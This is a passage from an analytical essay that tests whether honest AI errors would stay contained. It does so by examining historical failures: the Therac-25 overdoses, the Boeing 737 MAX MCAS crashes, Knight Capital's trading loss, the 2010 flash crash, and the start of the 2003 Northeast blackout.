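The amount of harm also depended on how often the faults were triggered. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on system safety, that the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. A fault that affects treatment after treatment can do far more damage with a single machine. In Zaragoza, Spain, in December 1990, an accelerator that had just come back from repair injured at least 27 patients in ten days, and 11 of them died. In San José, Costa Rica, in 1996, a mistake in calculating one machine's dose rate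 led to overdoses for 115 patients in about five weeks and killed at least 13. The Therac-25's faults harmed fewer people but lasted much longer, partly because they occurred so rarely that they were hard to reproduce.

It is harder to judge how the toll would have grown with more machines. Six accidents in 19 months is about one every 99 days. With 1,100 machines and the same accident rate per machine, there would have been about one a day. If investigators still needed 19 months, about 600 patients would have received overdoses. If they needed only six accidents, they would have finished within a week and the toll would have been the same. The true toll would probably have been between six and 600. More accidents would have produced more evidence, but the first three produced very little because each hospital examined its own case and AECL denied that there was a pattern, and the breakthrough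 came from a repeat accident at one hospital.

The accidents support the locality argument in that an honest error stayed within the machine's reach, and people eventually found and corrected it. They give much less support to the claim that people notice errors promptly. Patients' injuries were the only real sign of how serious the problem was, and even severe burns did not lead the staff at Marietta or Yakima to the cause. The small number of machines and the one-patient limit support the limited-delegation reply, and neither had anything to do with the quality of the software or the speed of the response.

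Shah and colleagues expect safety engineering to keep mistakes from becoming severe, provided that people keep applying it. The Therac-20's interlocks did that, but AECL left equivalent protection out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found that engineers were still often replacing hardware backups with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and that similar radiation overdoses were still happening.

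## MCAS and why the crashes ended at two

Flight software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) helped bring down two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Hospitals using the Therac-25 took months to suspect the machine, whereas the US regulator knew within days of the Lion Air crash that MCAS was probably involved. That knowledge did not prevent the second crash, which happened 132 days after the first.

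### Why Boeing added the software

When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing had to choose between designing a new aircraft and modifying the 737. Modification was faster and cheaper (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*). It also let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certify the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, which spared airlines costly simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down.

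MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During flight testing, Boeing increased how far it could move the stabiliser per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents about the change, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. Boeing mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff but minimised its significance, The Columbian reported.

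The fullest account of these events is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation. It describes a December 2018 presentation in which Boeing acknowledged that its engineers had analyzed possible failures before the redesign and had not repeated the analysis afterward. If a system's power limits the harm it can do, as Carlsmith argues, then the redesign quadrupled that limit for MCAS.

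### From one bad sensor to a dive

Both accidents began with a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. At too high an angle the wing stalls, meaning that it loses lift. The failure then developed in a loop:

1. The sensor gave a falsely high reading.
2. The flight control computer relied on that sensor alone for MCAS, although the aircraft had two.
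3. With the flaps retracted and the pilot flying by hand, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
4. The pilot used a switch on the control column to move the stabiliser back.
5. The reading was still high, so a few seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Boeing's engineers had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. Boeing had also not rated an MCAS failure as catastrophic, so MCAS relied on one sensor without a backup, according to the inspector general's report as quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. The FAA required every MAX to have a cockpit alert that warned pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked on fewer than 20% of the planes because Boeing had tied it to an optional extra.

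Some people at Boeing had come close to predicting the Lion Air accident. In June 2016 an employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and an engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The next day another engineer asked about a test pilot's trouble with repeated MCAS activations. A colleague answered that he did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", as the Lion Air crew later did.

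Boeing treated the pilots as the backup, or "on the loop" in Scharre's terms, and assumed they would respond correctly within four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board later pointed out that Boeing's assumption ignored the many other warnings that a bad sensor would set off at the same time.

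Most pilots also did not know that the system existed. In March 2016, the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. That made it difficult for anyone there to recognise what the system could do.

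On 28 October 2018, the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft. They were flying from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly installed sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The crew did not record the most serious symptoms in the maintenance log, so the aircraft took off the next morning with the fault still in place.

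### The 132 days between the crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive. The agency warned that a falsely high reading from one sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". It told pilots to respond with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which is a stabiliser that moves without a command. FAA officials had deleted the only mention of MCAS from the draft. They later explained that the pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS, so naming it might have caused confusion in an emergency.

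Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was clearly insufficient. In her view, pilots needed to understand what MCAS did and to train for its failure. The symptoms of a bad sensor differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so the problem took longer to diagnose. The Ethiopian crew's experience supports part of her criticism. According to Ethiopia's investigators, the crew cut power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move it with the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

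Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, under pressure from customers for more information about the crash. On 27 November, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union and predicted a software repair in "maybe six weeks-ish". One Boeing official said that MCAS and a trained pilot were both "part of the system". A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots had not known MCAS was on the aircraft.

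In early December the FAA estimated the danger using its standard method for safety problems in a fleet already in service, which its *TARAM Handbook* sets out. With the directive in force but MCAS not repaired, the analysis projected about 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said similar analyses for other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

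### Why flying continued on that estimate

Fifteen crashes is a shocking number, but the analysis spread them over 30 years and a fleet 12 times larger than the one then flying. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years amounts to 144,000 aircraft-years, so the projection implies one crash for roughly every 9,350 aircraft-years. The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019. If about 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until then, they would accumulate some 233 aircraft-years, and the chance of another crash in that time would be about 1 in 40. (Marco Eagle gives the fleet's life as about 45 years, which would make the chance a third smaller.)

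A 1 in 40 chance of losing an airliner is still high by the standards of modern aviation, but it helps explain why officials thought they could wait. An FAA representative quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* said the agency had known from the start that an unsafe condition existed, and that such analyses often exaggerate the danger. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff that what the agency learned about MCAS after the first crash had raised no serious concerns for him, because the design philosophy relied on pilots to intervene. He was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off".

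The estimate depended on the assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing's test pilot had failed to do so in time, but Boeing could find no record that it had told the FAA. Investigators know of three airline flights on which MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor, and two of them crashed. If two crews in three fail instead of one in 100, the risk is 67 times greater. The same analysis would then have projected about 1,000 crashes over the fleet's life, and between one and two before July 2019. Three flights are too few to measure how often pilots fail, but they make a failure rate of 1% very doubtful.

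The Columbian reported that a panel of the US National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the method. The FAA declined to discuss the December analysis with the newspaper. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the fault between the two crashes.

### What ended it

After the second crash, regulators in other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did. China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several others had done so by 12 March 2019. That evening the FAA announced that its review showed "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the plane.

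One of its engineers had reached a different conclusion that day. A draft analysis put the risk to the fleet at more than 13 times the level in the agency's guidelines, according to the Reuters report *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. It also suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, according to Newser's *Watchdog*. The engineer never finished the draft, and managers did not review it, because detailed flight data had not arrived.

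The data came the next morning, when Boeing showed Bahrami on an urgent call that the tracks of the two flights matched. Investigators at the crash site had also found a part showing that the flaps were retracted, the position in which MCAS can activate. Bahrami advised the acting administrator to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so that afternoon. CNN (2023) reported that the inspector general later found that waiting for detailed data was typical of the FAA, but that the agency's procedures were outdated.

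Several features of aviation made it possible to stop the crashes at two. Nobody can overlook the crash of an airliner, and airliners carry recorders and transmit their positions, so investigators could compare two accidents on different continents within days. Foreign regulators could act without waiting for the FAA. The fleet had only 387 aircraft, spread over 59 airlines, and passengers could travel on other aircraft. By contrast, when regulators considered stopping use of the Therac-25, they had to weigh the danger against patients' need for treatment.

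The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. During that time, the FAA and other investigators identified seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Boeing submitted a new software design that used both flight control computers at once.

All 387 aircraft had the same fault, but a bad sensor had to trigger it, and sensors fail on one aircraft at a time. That gave people a chance to learn from the first crash before the whole fleet was affected. A fault triggered on every aircraft at once, for example by a particular date, would have left no such chance. With half the fleet in the air and 173 people on each aircraft, the average in the two crashes, it could have killed more than 30,000 people in minutes. Aircraft have other protections against faults of that kind, but copies of the same software can easily share a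 trigger as well as a defect.

### The crash rate and the toll

The MAX had made roughly 500,000 flights by the second crash. This estimate assumes that each aircraft made five flights a day and that the fleet grew steadily between known points in Boeing's deliveries, from the first airline flights in May 2017 to about 240 aircraft at the first crash and 387 at the second. Two crashes in 500,000 flights is a rate of four per million, many times higher than for other modern airliners. With only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per million.

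The FAA's December projection implies a far lower rate. At five flights a day, 4,800 aircraft would make about 263 million flights in 30 years, so 15.4 crashes (the exact figure in the analysis) would be about 0.06 per million. Even the bottom of the plausible range is eight times higher. The gap is easiest to see in the chance of a crash during the next 60 days if all 387 aircraft had gone on flying:

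| Basis for the estimate | Chance of a crash within 60 days |
|---|---|
| Rate implied by the FAA's analysis of December 2018 | 0.7% |
| FAA engineer's draft of 12 March 2019 | 25% |
| Two crashes in about 500,000 flights | 37% |

The last row benefits from hindsight because it counts the second crash. Even so, the engineer's unfinished draft was much closer to that row than the analysis the FAA had relied on for three months.

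The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died during the recovery work in the Java Sea. Comparing the 346 deaths with the 2,900 the FAA projected, of which they are about 12%, makes the response look better than it was. The projection counted only crashes after Lion Air, spread over decades, and the first such crash came within 14 weeks of the analysis. The toll stayed at 346 because regulators stopped the flights. At four crashes per million flights, a full fleet of 4,800 would have lost an aircraft about every ten days. A delay of 132 days would then have allowed about 13 crashes, although a second crash so soon after the first would probably have shortened the delay.

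The MAX therefore supports the part of the locality argument about detecting errors much better than the part about acting on them. People noticed the error quickly and found its cause, but for four months those who knew about it judged the danger small enough to tolerate, and another 157 people died.

### How far this was an honest error

The crashes count as honest errors because nobody at Boeing wanted them, but the company's conduct was not honest in the everyday sense. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for those acts in a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manuals, and a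 jury acquitted him in 2022.

Barkett and colleagues prefer an explanation that does not depend on deliberate wrongdoing. They apply the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to accept a dangerous practice because no disaster has followed. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf, and each expansion of MCAS was assessed as acceptable. After the first crash, both Boeing and a draft FAA review concluded that the certification had complied with the rules. Barkett and colleagues see a similar weakness in AI companies, which define and conduct the safety tests that are supposed to constrain them. They acknowledge that their three historical cases cannot show how often such arrangements end in failure, because all three were disasters.

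The two explanations are compatible, since a few people can mislead a regulator that has grown used to trusting them. Withholding information also made the error harder to contain. Pilots could not prepare for a system they had never heard of, and the FAA might have questioned its 1% assumption if it had known about the test pilot's ten-second response time. But concealment does not explain the whole delay, because the FAA already knew that MCAS had played a part in the Lion Air crash when it made its projection, and it still let the aircraft fly.

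The criminal case has ended without a conviction. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. A year later the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. The deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant in place of an independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported, and a federal judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. Victims' families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the department had not violated their rights and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can bring the charge again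 if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

The appeal is named after Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband Mick, a United Nations employee, died on the Ethiopian flight. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Boeing admitted full responsibility for that crash in her civil case in Chicago. The jury awarded the family $29 million in August 2026, according to *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (CP24, 2026).

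## Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash

A fault in a share-trading program can do most of its damage before anyone understands it, whereas regulators had 132 days to act between the two 737 MAX crashes. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, made unwanted trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, by contrast, the programs involved apparently did what their owners had set them to do, but US share prices still fell by more than 5% in five minutes. Prices soon recovered.

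### A retired program at Knight

In 2011 and 2012 Knight handled about 10% of trading in shares listed on US exchanges. Its router, SMARS, took each customer's order (the parent order) and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the accident to changes Knight had made to this router over nine years.

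Knight stopped using the router's Power Peg function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg depended on a counter that added up the shares traded and ended the child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. Without the counter, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything started it, but nothing did for seven years.

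In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to open on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, an on-off marker attached to an order, that had once activated the old function. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. An order carrying the flag would now start the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The gradual release probably could not have exposed the mistake, since the exchange's programme was not yet open and customers had no reason to send orders that used the flag.

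The first signs came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened. Customers had sent some orders for early trading, and an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these emails before the opening, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

At 9:30 seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second.

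Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from because the account holding them collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen also lagged when trading was heavy. In Scharre's terms, they were on the loop, but the screen was not connected to the router and could not stop an order. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

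In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. Going back to the previous version, which Google's engineers describe as a quick remedy, made matters worse here because that version was safe only as long as no order carried the flag, and by then customers' orders did.

### What bounded Knight's loss

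Knight's $460 million loss averages about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second. The size of the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could later close its unwanted positions. When the router stopped, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

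These positions partly protected Knight against a movement in the whole market. If all share prices had fallen by 5%, the firm would have lost $175 million on the shares it owned and gained about $158 million on those it owed. If every position had been a purchase, the same fall would have cost Knight more than $330 million. This balance was unplanned and presumably came from the mix of buying and selling in the customers' orders.

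The harm to other people was smaller than Knight's loss. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Some traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, so much of the money Knight lost went to the people on the other side of its trades.

Knight had a limit that might have stopped the error almost at once. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million ceiling, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion in total, growing by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within about a second. A $200 million limit would have triggered in about 80 seconds, and at the same rate of loss Knight would have lost around $14 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns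 for some of its strategies.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. It used made-up data for a weekend test of its disaster recovery, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still quoting prices from that data, an error that cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a line to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the first case under a rule, adopted after the flash crash, that requires brokers to control such risks.

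The loss left Knight short of the liquid capital that regulators require of a broker. Within a week a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company, and in July 2013 Knight merged with one of them, the trading firm GETCO.

Knight's capital limited what its owners could lose, but not what the router could trade. At the same average rate, the router would have lost about $4 billion over a full trading day of six and a half hours. Much of that loss would have fallen on the firms that had to settle Knight's trades, unless one of them had cut Knight off first. The case therefore only partly supports Carlsmith's point about existing power. The router had a lot of power from the start, and the loss stayed at $460 million mainly because people stopped the router after 45 minutes.

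### The crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published the main official account of the flash crash in a joint report in September 2010. Investors were already nervous on the day of the crash because of Greece's finances and an uncertain election in Britain. The SEC's chairman testified a few days after the crash that the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies had fallen by about 1.5% by 2 p.m. that day.

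The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A holder gains or loses $50 per contract for every point the index moves. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports mentioned in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* identified it as Waddell & Reed.

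The company used a program to carry out the sale. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' description of the program, which aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of all trading in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If others traded 30,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 2,700 in the next.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The sale of 75,000 futures contracts begins |
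| 2:42 | The Dow is down 3.9% for the day |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes and prices steady |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, down 9.2% for the day |
| About 2:52 | The sale is complete |
| 3:08 | E-mini prices are nearly back to their earlier level |

At first, other traders bought the futures being sold. Some were firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and simultaneously sold the corresponding shares or funds, which spread the fall in prices to the stock market.

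By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number that morning. With so few buy orders, a small sale could move the price a long way. The CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, reported that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second when several traders together sold 1,100 contracts. Those contracts were worth less than $60 million, and the drop was about 1.2% of the index.

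### Feedback between trading programs

High trading volume does not always mean that a seller can find buyers, even for a small share of that volume, because the same contract can change hands many times without reaching anyone who wants to keep it. The joint report found that in 14 seconds just before the pause, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The selling program paced its sales by volume, so such trading led it to sell more.

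A simplified calculation shows how the two kinds of program could reinforce each other. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands *k* times in the next minute. That adds *k* trades to the volume, so the program sells 0.09 × *k* extra contracts in the minute after that. If *k* is 5, selling one contract leads to the sale of 0.45 more, then 0.2 more, and so on, for a total of about 1.8. If *k* is 12, each contract sold leads to the sale of 1.08 more, so the selling speeds up by itself.

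The order's size of 75,000 contracts limited this process, much like Scharre's magazine depth. Feedback could make the program sell faster but not sell more in total. The speed still mattered a great deal. According to the joint report, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using methods that accounted for price and time. On 6 May the sale took about 20 minutes.

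Many investors had also placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if a price falls to a set level, so each fall in price could trigger sales that caused the next one. Many trading firms had set their programs to pause after an unusual price movement so that people could check for errors. This was a sensible precaution for each firm against an accident like Knight's, but when many firms paused together, the market lost buyers it needed.

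The exchange's own pause had the opposite effect because it stopped trading for everyone at once. The exchange's computers halt E-mini trading when a chain of stop orders would otherwise move the price by more than six points. For five seconds traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Sellers therefore could not push the price down further while buyers returned. Trading then reopened with an auction at about 1,056 points, and the price rose by more than 40 points.

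The program sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in about the next seven, so it sold roughly twice as fast while prices recovered as it had while they fell. The size of the sale alone therefore can't explain the crash, and the number of willing buyers at each moment must have mattered at least as much.

### Trades at absurd prices

The pause covered only the futures market. Some shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, because there were few real buyers for stop-loss orders and other sales. Some orders were filled at stub quotes, which are prices such as one cent that trading firms post to meet a duty to quote, without expecting anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came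 from members of the public.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from the 2:40 price. If a share was worth $40 at 2:40, a sale at $15 was cancelled but a sale at $17 stood, and the second seller lost $23 a share. The rule could also hurt buyers. Someone who bought at $15 and resold at $30 would have the purchase cancelled but still have to deliver a share, and replacing it would cost about $40.

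No one had known in advance which trades would be cancelled. The CME Group (2010) asked regulators to set standards for such cancellations beforehand and wanted the stock exchanges to adopt brief pauses like its own. Standards known in advance can help contain a crash because buyers may stay away from a falling market if they think their purchases might later be cancelled.

Authorities said the crash erased $1 trillion in market value within minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). That roughly equals Carlsmith's threshold for high-impact damage, but the comparison is misleading because most people who held their shares from 2:30 to 3:08 lost very little in that time. The lasting losses fell on people who traded at bad prices that the exchanges let stand, and those losses were certainly a tiny part of the trillion.

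### The dispute over causes

The joint report treated the large sale as the trigger but noted that the day was volatile and buyers were few. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summed up the findings by saying that "there was no one culprit".

CME Group defended the seller, describing its orders as legitimate and consistent with normal practice. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the company sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the three and a half minutes before the pause, when prices fell most steeply, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. The exchange was defending its own market as well as a customer, but nobody seems to dispute its figures.

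The 1.3% is a poor measure of the pressure on prices because a day's volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands. The sale was very large compared with the number of contracts that traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 trading accounts from 3 to 6 May. They found that the fast firms together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and never more than 6,000 when combined with slower traders of the same type. The fund company had sold 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause.

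CME Group's figure for the last minutes, which puts the program's share of sales below 5%, is a stronger objection. The share may have been low partly because the program set its pace by the previous minute's trading. When volume doubles from one minute to the next, a program aiming at 9% makes only 4.5% of current sales. But even if that explains the low share, other traders did most of the selling when prices fell fastest, and the program could have caused their sales only indirectly.

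Kirilenko and colleagues also asked whether the fast firms behaved unusually on 6 May. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders by their behaviour on the three previous days, then compared how these accounts traded as prices changed each second. The pattern was the same on all four days. The fast traders tended to buy in the same seconds as prices rose and to sell as they fell, whereas the slower market makers tended to do the reverse. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell considerably further.

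*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. This is compatible with the finding that their behaviour was normal, because selling into a falling price may be harmful only when there are few buyers. The later version does not claim that the fast firms' trading caused the price changes, because trading and prices influence each other.

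The study and the official report are not fully independent, because the regulators used an early analysis by the same researchers. Kirilenko and colleagues mention several other accounts. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund company's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would mean its selling put much less pressure on prices. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately. They also suggested that the usual arbitrage between the futures and the main S&P 500 fund had broken down.

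### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the CFTC accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of manipulating the E-mini and contributing to the conditions behind the crash (CFTC, 2015). Sarao practised spoofing, placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts. A large number of offers to sell makes a fall look likely, so others lower their prices and the spoofer can buy cheaply.

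Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), one of his programs typically placed five large sell orders slightly above the market price. As the price moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually in less than half a second, so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. He activated this program about 14 times on 6 May 2010, and while it ran, his false orders made up more than 20% of all offers to sell. He gained at least $12.9 million from spoofing over several years.

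The plea agreement's account of the facts does not mention the flash crash. But in a separate settlement that the CFTC (2016) announced, Sarao admitted the allegations in the agency's complaint. That admission is weak evidence about the cause of the crash, because a defendant making a deal has no special knowledge of why thousands of other traders stopped buying.

The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, claimed only that Sarao contributed to an imbalance between offers to sell and offers to buy, and that this imbalance was one of several causes of the crash. By early afternoon, there were more than twice as many offers to sell as offers to buy. As a rough illustration, if the ratio was exactly 2 and Sarao had placed a fifth of the offers to sell, removing his would have reduced it to 1.6. Most of the imbalance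 would have remained, though his orders may also have led other people to sell.

FindKnowDo's commentary *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that Sarao's spoofing did not cause the crash, because he did the same thing thousands of times over a long period. He used the program more than 3,600 times in all, including on the two days before the crash, which shows that spoofing was not enough to cause a crash by itself. But this does not rule out that his orders contributed on a day when the market was already short of buyers.

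A judge spared Sarao jail in January 2020. His conduct makes the flash crash a less clear example of honest error, because he wanted to mislead other traders and move prices. But he did not need a crash to make money, and there is no sign that he or anyone else tried to cause one.

### Whether any program erred

Knight's router had a definite defect. The SEC concluded that a second technician could have found the missing update, and that a test in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped. It is hard to identify a similar defect in the flash crash. The selling program sold 75,000 contracts at about the pace its owner had chosen. The fast firms' programs traded as they had all week, arbitrage programs kept prices in line between markets, and stop-loss orders sold when prices fell, as investors had requested.

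The most likely mistake was the fund company's decision to let the program sell regardless of price. A minimum price would have stopped the selling early in the price decline, but it might have left the company unprotected. People chose how much to delegate to the program, and it carried out their instructions correctly. Tests of the program by itself would probably have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from how other traders' programs would respond on a day with few buyers.

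This is a problem for the locality argument, because there was no faulty system to notice and correct. It also weakens Carlsmith's point about existing power. The program controlled a sale worth $4.1 billion, and the fall in market value was more than 200 times larger, though most of it lasted only minutes. Shah and colleagues would probably class such an event as a structural risk rather than a mistake, because no single system was at fault.

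The exchange's five-second pause still worked because it responded to the price, so nobody had to identify a faulty program first. Knight had no such mechanism, and its staff spent 45 minutes trying to find the fault while the router kept trading.

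## The 2003 blackout and failures that cascade

Knight's staff knew something was wrong as soon as the market opened, but on 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, a power company in northern Ohio, worked for almost an hour and a half without realising that their alarm software had failed. In that time the company lost three major transmission lines. The failures then spread across an area of eight US states and Ontario where about 50 million people lived.

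The fullest account of the blackout is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The blackout resembles Shah and colleagues' example of an AI agent that burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They expect such errors to stay small, but in 2003 the errors cascaded into a large blackout.

### How one lost line overloads the others

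Grids in 2003 could not store much electricity economically, so power plants had to match customers' use from moment to moment. Generators across eastern North America turn in step, and the current alternates 60 times a second. If customers use more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and this frequency falls. A large change in frequency can damage the generators.

Grid operators can adjust how much power each plant produces, but they mostly can't choose which lines it takes. The power divides among all available paths, and more flows where there is less resistance. When a line disconnects, the power it was carrying moves to the other lines almost instantly.

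Suppose a city draws 900 megawatts (MW) through three identical lines, each carrying 300 MW and able to carry 500. If one line disconnects, the other two carry 450 MW each and the city keeps full power. If a second disconnects, the last line has to carry 900 MW, almost twice its limit. Operators therefore need to act after the first loss. If they reduce the power the city brings in by 400 MW, a single line can carry the rest. They can do this by running more power plants inside the city or by shedding load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers. Industry rules gave operators 30 minutes after each loss to make the grid safe against the next one.

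### The silent alarm

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:31 p.m. | A generating unit near Cleveland shuts down, so FirstEnergy has to import more power |
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| 3:05 | The first major line touches a tree and disconnects while carrying 44% of its limit |
| 3:32 | The second does the same at 88% |
| 3:41 | The third does the same at 93% |
| 3:39–4:05 | Smaller lines overload and disconnect one after another |
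| 4:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects |
| 4:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
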